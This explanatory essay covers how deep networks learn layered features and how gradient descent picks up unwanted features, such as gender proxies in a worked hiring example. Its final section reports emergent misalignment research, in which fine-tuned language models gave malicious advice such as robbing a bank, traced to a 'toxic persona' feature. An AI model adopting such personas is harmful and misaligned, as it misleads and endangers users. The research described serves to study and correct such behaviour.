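Training lowers the error at a network's output and sets no targets for the layers in between. Even so, simple features usually end up in the lower layers and more specific ones in the upper layers. This is partly because receptive fields grow with depth. To explain the rest, we need to know whether a deep network can represent a layered solution more compactly than a shallow network can, why gradient descent would find that solution, and what properties the data must have.

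Most explanations of why gradient descent finds it rely on the same argument:

1. The thing to be recognised consists of parts, which consist of smaller parts.
2. A part correlates with the answer on its own. A photograph that contains whiskers is more likely than average to have the label "cat".
3. A lower layer can therefore learn to detect the part while the layers above it are still useless.
4. The next layer then starts from parts instead of pixels, so it has an easier problem.

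The second step carries most of the weight, and it doesn't hold for every task.

### What depth saves

If an object has four parts and each part can look ten different ways, a network that matches whole objects in one step has to cover 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. Detecting the parts first reduces this to 4 × 10 = 40 patterns, and another neuron can combine the four results.

A shallow network doesn't have to match whole objects one by one, so this comparison isn't a proof. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (2016) proves that, for one family of convolutional networks, almost every function that a moderately sized deep network can compute would require a shallow network of exponential size. But a deep network of moderate size can model strong correlations between only some sets of image patches, so its advantage depends on its pooling layers, which determine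 those sets.

Results like this are about what a network can represent, but gradient descent may still fail to find the right weights, as Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*.

### Parity, where the argument fails

A function can be easy for a layered network to represent but very hard for it to learn. Parity is an example. Each input is +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of the inputs. If the subset has eight members, a network can compute the answer in three small layers by multiplying the inputs in pairs, multiplying the four results in pairs, and then multiplying the last two. But none of the intermediate products correlates with the answer. Even someone who knew seven of the eight inputs would have only a 50% chance of guessing the product.

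*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) shows that when the labels are the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs, the gradient is almost the same whichever subset it is, and that a deeper or wider network does not help. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, and the parities of any two are uncorrelated. With the squared loss, the labels affect each gradient entry only through their correlation with a fixed function of the input. No single function can correlate noticeably with more than a few of these parities, so the gradient contains almost no information about which one produced the labels.

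Small parities are an exception, since there are only 4,060 ways to choose, for example, three inputs out of 30. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) finds that, when memory is limited or the training is noisy, networks can learn random parities only if the size of the subset stays constant as the number of inputs grows. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent on small batches can also learn large parities in a reasonable time if it starts from a carefully constructed network, which does not depend on the subset. Ordinary networks start from random weights, so we can infer little about them from this result.

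Ren, Wang and Lee studied a function that includes a full parity but is still learnable. For eight inputs, and without its scaling factors, it is:

(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The last term would be a hard parity problem by itself. But x₁x₂ is also a term in the sum, so it correlates with the answer, and a first layer can find it. Once the network has x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, the four-way term is the product of two features, and the eight-way term follows in the same way.

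Ren, Wang and Lee prove that a network can learn such functions efficiently if its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. They also prove that networks of any fixed depth cannot even approximate these functions once there are enough inputs, if the networks' width and weights stay within certain limits. This is because such a network behaves almost like a sum of products of only a few inputs each, while much of the function consists of products of many inputs. Earlier results that covered learning as well as representation mostly compared two-layer networks with three-layer ones.

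The proof has narrow assumptions. The inputs are independent random signs with none of the structure of a photograph. The limit on fixed-depth networks applies only to smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The deep network learns one layer at a time by a method that adjusts individual weights in turn.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) turned the argument from correlated parts into an artificial task they could vary and measure. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) describes the kind of structure they had in mind. A dog has a head and limbs, the head has eyes, a nose and a mouth, and these consist of simple textures and edges. Each feature can appear in several equivalent forms.

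Their Random Hierarchy Model generates each example from the top down. It starts with a class and replaces it with a group of high-level features. It then replaces each feature with a group of lower-level features, and so on down to the symbols that the network receives as input. Five numbers define a task:

- n, the number of classes
- L, the number of levels of replacement
- s, the number of features in a group
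- m, the number of interchangeable groups for each class or feature, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms
- v, the number of different features available at each level

The researchers draw the replacement rules at random and keep them fixed for the whole task. No group can stand for two different features, so every input has exactly one interpretation. During training, the network receives only the finished string and its class.

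Here is a small instance with two classes, two levels, groups of two, three synonyms and three features per level:

| Class or feature | Interchangeable pairs |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB, AC, BA |
| Class 2 | AA, BC, CA |
| A | xy, yz, zx |
| B | xx, yx, zz |
| C | xz, yy, zy |

To generate an example of class 1, one might choose AB, then replace A with yz and B with xx, which gives "yzxx". Other synonyms for A and B could give "xyzz". The two strings differ at every position but have the same hidden features. The 15 rules generate 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 different strings.

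A learner that knows nothing about A, B and C can still discover them by counting. Across all 54 strings, each possible first pair occurs this many times:

| First pair | Hidden feature | Times in class 1 | Times in class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy, yz or zx | A | 6 each | 3 each |
| xx, yx or zz | B | 3 each | 3 each |
| xz, yy or zy | C | 0 each | 3 each |

Pairs have the same counts exactly when they stand for the same feature, so the class label can be used to identify which pairs are interchangeable.

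Gradient descent can use these counts. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a single training step in a simplified network that reads only the first pair. It has one input for each possible pair, and all the weights from these inputs to the hidden neurons start equal. The step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the pair's count in a class and an even split between the classes. For class 1, that difference is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 for each of the A pairs, 3 − 3 = 0 for the B pairs and 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 for the C pairs. Each hidden neuron's update multiplies these differences by the neuron's own random output weights, but its weights from xy, yz and zx always stay equal. After one step, the neuron responds in the same way to every version of the hidden feature.

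The next layer's problem is then much smaller. It has to sort six pairs of features into two classes, instead of 54 strings.

### How many examples are enough

The counts above come from the full set of strings. In a small sample, chance could easily make xy look different from yz. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated how many training examples, P, it takes for the real differences to exceed this noise. The relative difference between features is about √(mv/mᴸ), and the relative noise is about √(nmv/P). They are equal when:

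P = n × mᴸ

Each additional level multiplies the requirement by m because it adds another random choice between the class and the input, which weakens the correlation between them.

The researchers then trained deep convolutional networks on many such tasks, using ordinary gradient descent on all layers at once. The number of examples needed to reduce the error to a tenth of the chance level closely followed the formula. Deep fully connected networks gave similar results, but fully connected networks with only two layers did far worse. On two-level hierarchies, the two-layer networks needed a roughly constant fraction of all possible inputs just to reduce the error to 70% of the chance level.

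The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With n = m = v = 8 and groups of two, the two quantities compare as follows:

| Levels | Input length | Examples for a deep network, by the formula | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

In a further experiment, the researchers set up training so that the hidden weights barely changed and the deep networks learned no new features. These networks also suffered from the curse of dimensionality, even when their layers matched the levels of the hierarchy, so depth helps only if training can change the features.

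In the other experiment, the researchers chose rules under which every group was equally common in every class. A group by itself then gave no information about the class, as in parity. The accuracy of deep networks stayed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. This is the most direct evidence for the second step of the argument, because the experiment removed the correlations without changing the network or the layered structure.

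### Ignoring which version appeared

Cagnetta and colleagues also replaced groups in an input with synonyms and measured how much a hidden layer's activations changed, relative to the change caused by switching to an unrelated input. A score of 1 means that the synonyms change the activations as much as an unrelated input does, and 0 means that the activations stay the same.

With enough training examples, the scores fell close to zero in the expected order of layers. Replacing the lowest-level groups barely affected the second layer, replacing groups at either of the two lowest levels barely affected the third, and so on. The scores fell at the same training-set size as the error on new inputs. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 is similar because it responds alike to two versions of one feature, a head facing left and a head facing right.

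The networks learned to ignore synonyms at every level at about the same training-set size, rather than learning the lower levels from smaller training sets. A later proof by Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, suggests why. In their analysis, the lowest level needs the most examples because it is furthest from the class and correlates most weakly with it, so a training set large enough for that level is large enough for all the others.

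### Proofs for training one layer at a time

The formula n × mᴸ came from experiments and an approximate calculation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved that a deep convolutional network can learn these hierarchies from a number of examples that grows at about the same rate, mᴸ. They train the lowest layer to predict the class from the first group of symbols alone, then freeze it and train the next layer on its outputs in the same way. Each layer learns roughly how likely each class is for a given group, as in the counting table. The next layer uses these probabilities in place of the hidden feature, which is never given to the network.

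The proof rests on three conditions that could also apply to other tasks. The answer must correlate with the lower-level parts. A lower layer must be able to learn from that correlation without distorting its features to fit structure that belongs higher up. The features it learns must be distinct enough for the next layer to use. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* had shown in 2019 that gradient descent can learn simple tree-shaped logic circuits layer by layer under a condition like the first, that the individual gates correlate with the final output.

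For the Random Hierarchy Model, the researchers also assume that the network's designer knows the group size, that no group is ambiguous, and that no group is too rare. They prove only the result for deep networks. Experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues support the claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples, but it is still a conjecture.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves a result for much deeper hierarchies by assuming much more informative data. Each example comes with all of its labels, including the simple ones. A photograph of a car might also have labels for wheels, windows, dark areas and curves. The simplest labels must be easy to compute from the input, and every other label must be easy to compute from simpler ones. A residual network, the general type that ResNet-50 belongs to, can then learn all the labels even if the data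 doesn't identify which are simple. Learning one level of the hierarchy may take several layers, because the network's predictions for that level must be reliable before later layers can build on them.

Daniely's theorem relies heavily on the extra labels. He notes that the final label could depend on a cryptographic calculation, which would probably be impossible to learn from that label alone. He argues that people do provide extra labels on a large scale, since the internet contains an enormous number of labels of varying complexity. But he acknowledges that a training photograph usually has only one label, such as "dog" or "animal", even when several apply. His theorem does not cover that case. It also doesn't explain why a network trained only on final categories develops detectors for curves, which nobody labelled.

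### A spectral account

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, replace gradient descent with a simpler procedure that shows which features a layer would select. For every pair of current features, zᵢ and zⱼ, they calculate an average over the training examples:

Cᵢⱼ = average of (y × zᵢ × zⱼ)

Here y is the label, shifted to average zero. These numbers form a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are the directions whose squared activations correlate most strongly with the label. The procedure keeps these directions, passes them through random weights and a nonlinear function, and repeats the calculation on the result. Methods based on eigenvectors are called spectral.

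The procedure can detect the parity of two inputs but not of four. If y = x₁x₂, then C₁₂ is 1, which identifies the pair. If y = x₁x₂x₃x₄, every entry of C is zero. Dandi and colleagues conclude that depth helps when each stage of a task leaves a simple statistical trace in the features the network already has; a layered structure alone is not enough.

The procedure can be derived from gradient descent under special conditions: early in training, with one layer trained at a time and very small starting weights that shrink from layer to layer. It was tested on real images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where the task was to tell animals from vehicles. The first layer produced a colour-sensitive filter, then filters for contrast and edges, without backpropagation. In deeper layers, a feature that had responded to edges in general became selective for more structured patterns.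 This suggests simple correlations with the label are enough to produce some of the familiar early features.

*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) uses a related procedure to estimate how much depth could reduce the number of training examples needed. Its artificial target applies one quadratic step to d random inputs and another to the results. Methods with fixed features need about d⁴ examples. If there are √d intermediate features, finding them first should reduce the number to about d²·⁵. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. Experiments with 80 to 140 inputs agree with this estimate, but the proof relies on an unproven conjecture that the procedure recovers the intermediate features. The bounds that the researchers did prove cover only smaller numbers of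 intermediate features.

### Training all layers at once

None of these 2026 proofs covers the usual practice of training all of a network's layers together. The main evidence that this practice arrives at a hierarchy comes from Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, in which networks trained this way matched the formula and learned to ignore synonyms. Their mathematical analysis of gradient descent covers only one step in a simplified network.

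When Dandi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 one layer at a time, each layer's features moved towards those of the spectral procedure while they were training that layer. This step-by-step pattern disappeared when they trained all the layers together. Joint training also needed less data and less time than layer-by-layer training to outperform the spectral procedure, so it does something useful that the simplified account leaves out.

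One possible explanation is backward feature correction, in which training the upper layers also corrects faulty features in the lower ones. Ren, Dandi and colleagues cite an example by Allen-Zhu and Li in which training one layer at a time fails and this correction is necessary.

### Do real images and text fit the assumptions?

BagNets classify photographs well using small, separate patches, which is good evidence that parts of a photograph correlate with the answer. These parts don't have to belong to the object, as with the fingers around the tench. The same reasoning applies to properties that nobody wants a network to use.

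The BagNets also show a gap in the argument. Correlated parts explain why a network learns the parts, but it will learn how they fit together only if this reduces the error further. In the small example above, the first pair alone often leaves the class uncertain, so the learner has to combine features to do well. On ImageNet, a network can already classify well from separate patches, which leaves less error to drive the learning of whole objects. That may be why many ImageNet networks depend so little on the arrangement of parts.

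Other assumptions of the Random Hierarchy Model are clearly false for real images. Each group in the model has only one meaning, but a dark disc in an image could be a pupil, a button or a wheel. Parts of real images also overlap, vary in size and differ greatly in how common they are. The original model has no errors or uneven frequencies, though Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding both.

The researchers made one rough comparison with real data. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and if it had three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, the formula would require about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is weak evidence for the formula because the range is wide and the researchers chose numbers of levels and synonyms that seemed reasonable instead of measuring them.

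Text is a less certain case. Sentences contain phrases, which contain words, and different phrases can play the same role, but many words are ambiguous. Some of the tokens a language model must predict depend on simple patterns and others on the meaning of a whole passage, which loosely resembles Daniely's mixture of simple and complex labels. But each position has only one correct token, not a full list of labels. Cagnetta and colleagues propose testing whether language models learn to ignore synonyms as their theory predicts, but their experiments used only images and artificial data.

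In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that a general theory will emerge, but they write that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Researchers can inspect every training example and still be unable to describe the whole dataset precisely enough to check whether it meets a theorem's assumptions.

Correlation with a label also can't explain every hierarchy. Lee and colleagues' network developed its edge detectors without any labels, so training it to model the images themselves must have produced them.

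## Why the same training produces features nobody wanted

Gradient descent strengthens a detector whenever doing so reduces the error on the training examples, whether or not anyone wanted the detector.

An unwanted feature is one that a network has learned but that its designers or users do not want it to have, or to use, for a given task. A feature for a person's likely gender helps a language model choose between "her keys" and "his keys" after "Maria forgot", and few people would object to that. The same feature becomes objectionable if a firm uses the model to rank job applicants. Someone worried about unfair rankings objects to the model using the feature, which takes an intervention to establish, but someone worried about privacy may object once a probe can read the feature, even if the model doesn't use it.

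### Shortcuts, proxies, noise and biased outputs

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data, but not for the reason the designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcuts more strictly by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it no longer does once the model is in use.

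By this stricter definition, a gender feature in a hiring model may not be a shortcut. If the same managers keep making the same kind of decisions, gender will keep predicting them, and the model would lose no accuracy on next year's applications. An image network that recognises a tench by the angler's fingers does rely on a shortcut, but hardly anyone would find it offensive.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses "proxy" for a feature correlated with a protected class, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions can lead to indirect discrimination. In the hiring case, first names and membership of a women's chess club are both proxies. A network may compute the gender feature from such proxies. It could also use the names without computing gender, by learning a separate small penalty for each one.

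Noise is a chance pattern in one set of examples that would not recur in another. A biased output is a difference in how a model treats groups, and it can occur without a gender feature. For example, a model that scores only years of experience may rank men higher on average. A gender feature also doesn't always bias the output, since the network may not use it.

### A gap of 24 hires

Suppose a firm trains a model on 1,000 past applicants, of whom 400 men and 100 women were qualified. The firm hired 240 of the qualified men, 30 of the qualified women and no one else. If the model uses only qualification, its best prediction for a qualified applicant is the hiring rate for that whole group, 270 out of 500, or 54%.

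| Qualified applicants | Number | Predicted hires | Actual hires | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 216 | 240 | +24 |
| Women | 100 | 54 | 30 | −24 |

The gaps are sums of residual errors. Across all 500 people they cancel, so changing the single prediction of 54% can't improve the model. To see what happens when the model also has access to gender, add an input g that is 1 for women and 0 for men, with a weight w that starts at zero. The prediction for a qualified applicant is then:

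p = 0.54 + w × g

Count a hire as 1 and a rejection as 0. With the squared loss, the gradient entry for w is again minus the residual error times the input, here added up over all the applicants. Since g is 0 for men, only the women count:

∂E/∂w = −(30 − 54) = 24

The 500 unqualified applicants add nothing to the gradient, because the model correctly predicts that the firm hired none of them. With a step size of 0.001, the first update changes w from 0 to −0.024, which lowers the prediction for a qualified woman from 54% to 51.6%. If training also adjusts the constant, the predictions end at 60% for qualified men and 30% for qualified women, which are the hiring rates in the firm's records. By then, the loss has fallen from 62.1 to 58.5.

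This is a reduction of only about 6%, because gender doesn't help predict which of the qualified men, or which of the qualified women, the firm chose. But the pattern is too strong to be noise. If each qualified woman had had a 54% chance of being hired, the number of women hired would usually have been within about 10 of 54.

### Twenty names and one hidden unit

Now suppose we remove the gender column but keep the first names. Suppose also that the women share 20 equally common names, with five qualified women per name. A model that uses only qualification predicts 2.7 hires per name, while the firm hired an average of 1.5, a gap of −1.2. If ten names had one hire each and ten had two, the gaps would be −1.7 and −0.7, both negative. Suppose the men also share 20 names, with 20 qualified men per name. The model predicts 10.8 hires for each name, and the firm hired 12, a gap of +1.2.

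A gap of 1.2 for five women is about as large as chance would usually produce, so no single female name gives much evidence. The evidence comes from all twenty together, and a hidden unit can collect it. Give the unit one input per name, which is 1 for applicants with that name, and let all 40 incoming weights start at 0.1. The unit's activation, h, is therefore 0.1 for everyone. Let its outgoing weight, v, start at −0.1, and set the constant to 0.55, so that the prediction for qualified applicants is still 54%:

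p = 0.55 + v × h = 0.55 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54

Backpropagation gives the gradient entry for each name's weight as minus the name's gap times v. For a female name, this is −(−1.2) × (−0.1) = −0.12. For a male name, it is −(1.2) × (−0.1) = 0.12. With a step size of 0.1, every female name's weight rises to 0.112 and every male name's falls to 0.088. No input encodes which names are female, but the unit now responds more strongly to all twenty female names than to any male one.

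The outgoing weight v does not change in the first step, because the unit responds equally to everyone and the gaps cancel. In the second step, its gradient entry is about 0.6, which moves it from −0.1 to about −0.16. As v grows in magnitude, the changes to the name weights get larger, and these changes make v grow further. If v had started at +0.1, the unit would have become a detector for male names in the same way.

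Any of the twenty names can activate the unit, so it computes an OR over cases, like the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads facing either way.

A network could also fit the data with twenty separate penalties and no such unit. But a shared unit can reduce the loss much faster if it already exists. A small gradient step reduces the loss by approximately the step size times the sum of the squared gradient entries. For twenty separate weights with gradient entries of 1.2, that sum is 20 × 1.2² = 28.8. For a single weight leading out of a unit that already has an activation of 1 for every female name, it is 24² = 576, twenty times as much. A firm that adapts an existing language model may therefore end up with a ranking that depends on gender sooner than a firm that trains a network from scratch.

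If the firm had hired men and women at the same rate (216 men and 54 women), both gaps in the table would be zero. Individual names would still have small gaps by chance, but some would be positive and others negative, so they would cancel in a unit that pooled them. Training would no longer push the network to build a gender detector or to remove one, so a detector left over from earlier training could remain.

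Researchers have run a close equivalent on artificial job applications. They calculated each candidate's score from competencies alone, then applied a penalty to the women's scores, as *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) explains. In *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020), a network trained on the penalised scores extracted gender information from numerical descriptions of the candidates' faces. Those descriptions came from a network trained to recognise individuals, not gender. When the researchers used the scores without the penalty, the gender information became irrelevant to the model. When they used the penalised scores but left gender information out of the input, the model was fairer but predicted those scores less well.

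Real data usually has no unpenalised score to train on instead. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) trains its models on the penalised scores because real recruitment records would typically contain biased decisions.

### The same table without a biased manager

The labels in the hiring example so far are biased, but the same table could come from managers who ignored gender. Suppose they hired every qualified applicant who had used a certain machine before, and the application form didn't ask about it. If 60% of the qualified men and 30% of the qualified women had used the machine, the firm would have hired 240 men and 30 women. The training data would be identical, so the gradient would be too. The network would learn gender as a stand-in for experience with the machine, a legitimate criterion missing from the data.

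Recording the machine experience would remove the push in this version, because there would be no error left for gender to explain. If the managers were biased, the push would remain. Someone who has only the training data can't tell which version is true.

A network can also learn gender without hiring decisions or other labels, because gender helps it predict the data. Suppose a language model has to choose between "her" and "his" after a name, and each is correct half the time overall. Without a gender feature, its average loss is one bit per choice. If a name's usual gender predicts the right pronoun 95% of the time, a model that uses it can reduce that loss to about 0.29 bits. Text contains very many such choices, so training strongly favours the feature. Le and colleagues' face neuron developed from unlabelled video frames for a similar reason.

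Features learned this way can influence a labelled task. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) examined a classifier built on a language model to predict people's professions from short biographies. Some of the features that strongly affected its answers responded to terms from medicine or academia, as one would hope. Others detected the word "he" or female names.

### Information that nobody trained for

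These explanations all involve reducing error, but networks also carry information that doesn't seem to reduce it. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to classify faces by gender, then trained a second, smaller network to predict race from the first one's last hidden layer. The second network was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always choosing the most common answer. Yet race and gender were almost unrelated in the data, with a correlation of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when all the training faces were of one race, accuracy on faces of four races was 61–62%. In another experiment, a network that predicted the scores of online reviews also held information about who wrote them.

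Song and Shmatikov's comparison with guessing does not show that training added this information. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images that varied in shape, texture and colour, and found that linear probes could read all three properties from the upper layers of untrained networks. When they trained a network to classify one property, the other two became harder to read but remained above chance. So some of what Song and Shmatikov found may be information that was present before training and remained because the task did not require removing it.

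Their second network also had hidden layers, so it could extract information that a linear probe would miss. The results show that race was readable, but not whether the classifier used it to decide gender.

### The argument and what can be said against it

For features that do affect the output, the hiring example follows a general argument with four premises:

1. Training changes the weights to reduce the error on the training data.
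2. The unwanted property correlates with the error that remains after the network has used its other features.
3. The network can compute the property from its input.
4. Nothing in the training penalises computing or using the property.

If all four hold, gradient descent pushes the network towards a detector for the property. The push may be too weak to have much effect, especially if other features reduce the same error first.

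When little error remains after a network has learned a legitimate feature, an unwanted feature can do little to reduce it further. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a network predicts people's professions from about 400,000 short biographies. Gender is not a separate input, but names and pronouns reveal it, and the researchers arranged the training data so that gender predicted profession. The words associated with each profession were so informative that gender added little. To make gender more useful by comparison, the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong.

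The data are partly at fault for unwanted features, since equal hiring rates remove the push in the hiring example. But the network also matters, because different networks can treat the same data differently. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave several networks artificial data with two useful features, one of which was easier to extract. They measured how much more each network relied on the easier feature than a statistically ideal classifier would. Networks without a nonlinear step were nearly unbiased. One hidden layer with ReLU was enough to create a bias towards the easier feature, and more layers increased it.

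*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that a preference for simple solutions can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. This can happen when one group's examples are harder to learn than another's. It also makes little sense to blame the data when a language model links "Maria" to "she", because the text is not wrong.

An unwanted feature may be accurate, which helps it reduce the error. In the version with the machine, a model that uses gender correctly predicts that the firm hired 60% of the qualified men and 30% of the qualified women. But it gives every qualified man a score of 60% and every qualified woman 30%. The 160 men who had never used the machine score twice as high as the 30 women who had, so the scores are badly wrong for these people even though they are accurate for each group. If the managers were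 biased, the feature is accurate only about what they did, which is not what the firm needs to know about its applicants.

The argument also doesn't explain why a network would learn gender instead of something else. An application contains many properties that correlate with past decisions, such as the applicant's school, postcode and style of writing. If several of them could reduce the same error, we can't predict from the premises alone which one the network will learn.

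### Easy features beat better ones

Hermann and Lampinen tested this by making two properties equally informative. In one dataset, shape and colour each identified the correct category every time. After training, probes could read colour from the networks almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in some layers shape was even harder to read than before training. When shape and texture were equally informative, the networks mainly kept shape. In the untrained networks, too, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

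Geirhos and colleagues reported the opposite result for shape and texture in networks trained on ImageNet. So neither property is inherently easier, and the outcome depends on the images and on what the starting network preserves.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen made the easier feature less reliable. The input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the digits encoded a feature that a single weighted sum could detect, and the other half encoded one that required XOR, which no single neuron can compute. The XOR feature matched the correct answer 90% of the time. The network relied on the XOR feature when the easy feature was a poor guide, but it already favored the easy feature when that feature was right only 80% of the time.

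Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found a more extreme version in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. A simple feature needs only one threshold, while a complex feature needs several pieces because the classes alternate in bands. When the data contained one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which perfectly predicted the class, the networks relied only on the simple feature. In one test, randomising all 249 complex features did not change the network's ability to separate the classes.

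They found the same with images. Each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a vehicle at the bottom. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly but used only the digit. GoogLeNet could still reach 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on the vehicles.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature right only 95% of the time, while the complex ones were still right every time. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy on new examples, but those trained with it still ignored the complex features and reached only about 95%. These networks scored between 98% and nearly 100% on their training examples, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the better features. In the hiring case, a model could likewise rely too heavily on an easy cue such as a first name,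 even when the rest of the application contains better evidence.

The derivation with the 24 hires suggests part of the reason. Learning depends on the residual error, so whichever feature reduces that error first leaves less of it to drive learning of the others. An easy feature has an early advantage because a useful detector for it may need only small changes to the starting weights.

### Predictivity and availability

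Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied each separately. To make one feature more available than the other, they enlarged its signal in the input or passed the competing feature through several random nonlinear layers. When the difference in availability was large enough, the networks relied more on the available feature even though it was less predictive.

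The same happened in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the category. An 18-layer residual network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why image classifiers often use backgrounds, which tend to be bigger than the objects in front of them. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under several simplifying assumptions, that availability creates a bias in very wide two-layer networks with ReLU but not in linear ones.

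The two quantities are harder to separate than these experiments suggest. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the correct label. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another one. Theoretical work often avoids such complications by assuming only two features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), for example, assumes that each example contains one core feature and one shortcut, and that separate groups of neurons detect them, but data such as job applications don't divide neatly into two features.

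### When more data makes an unwanted feature more likely

It is tempting to think that a network will abandon crude cues if it has enough data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when this is true and when it isn't. They treat learning as a way to describe the correct answers in as few bits as possible. The total cost of using a particular set of features is:

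cost of describing the model + N × extra bits per example

Here N is the number of training examples, and the extra bits are those needed because the model's predictions are worse than the best possible ones. Suppose a crude cue takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.5 extra bits per example, while a better feature takes 1,000 bits to describe and adds 0.1. The better feature uses fewer bits in total only when there are more than 2,250 examples.

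Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to decide whether the handwritten digit in an image was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data, they switched to the digit's shape. In another version, each image had a small watermark that was very informative in the training data but hard to learn, because there were many patterns to memorise. Networks relied on shape with moderate amounts of data, then switched to the watermarks with more, which would mislead them in a new setting. Across the versions, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, real networks switched gradually, and the theory assumes features that don't overlap.

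The hiring example resembles the watermarks more than the colours. In the firm's records, a qualified man had a 60% chance of being hired and a qualified woman 30%, so a model that ignores gender wastes about 0.042 bits per qualified applicant. For 500 people that is about 21 bits, which may be too little to justify building a gender detector from scratch, but for 50,000 it is about 2,100 bits. Collecting more biased labels therefore makes the detector more worthwhile.

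Marty and colleagues also suggest that earlier training on varied data reduces the extra information needed to learn complex features, because the network has already learned much of it. They present this as an advantage, since it could help a network find a robust solution from fewer examples. The same reasoning applies to unwanted features. A language model that already has a likely-gender feature, learned from predicting pronouns, would need only a few extra bits to connect it to a hiring decision.

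Most of these experiments used features that researchers had designed to differ in difficulty. None of them measured whether a first name is easier for a network to use than evidence of an applicant's skill. The experiments give good reason to expect networks to rely on easy cues more than the data justify, but they don't show how large the effect is in any particular model.

### Villains inside a language model

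Unwanted features don't have to be about the people described in the data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained further on computer code with security flaws also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated it at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

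OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of the company's language models, by continuing its training on small, specialised datasets. Each dataset had 6,000 requests with bad answers on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models misbehaved far outside that subject. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers did not behave like this.

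To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units. They recorded its activations on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 units whose activations had risen most. They then added each unit's direction to the original model's activations, a method called steering, and checked whether the answers became malicious. They kept the ten units with the strongest effects.

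In ordinary text, the strongest of these responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model produced malicious answers in the style of a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several other units responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

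Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned these personas during its original training, when it predicted text that included the words of many unpleasant people. A feature for such a character helps predict what the character will say next. During fine-tuning, strengthening the same feature reduced the loss by making bad car advice more probable. It also made many other kinds of bad behaviour more probable, because the feature was connected to them too. Like the detector for twenty names, this existing feature could reduce the error on many examples at once. Like the feature for likely gender, it is useful in some settings, such as writing a villain's dialogue, but unwanted in others.

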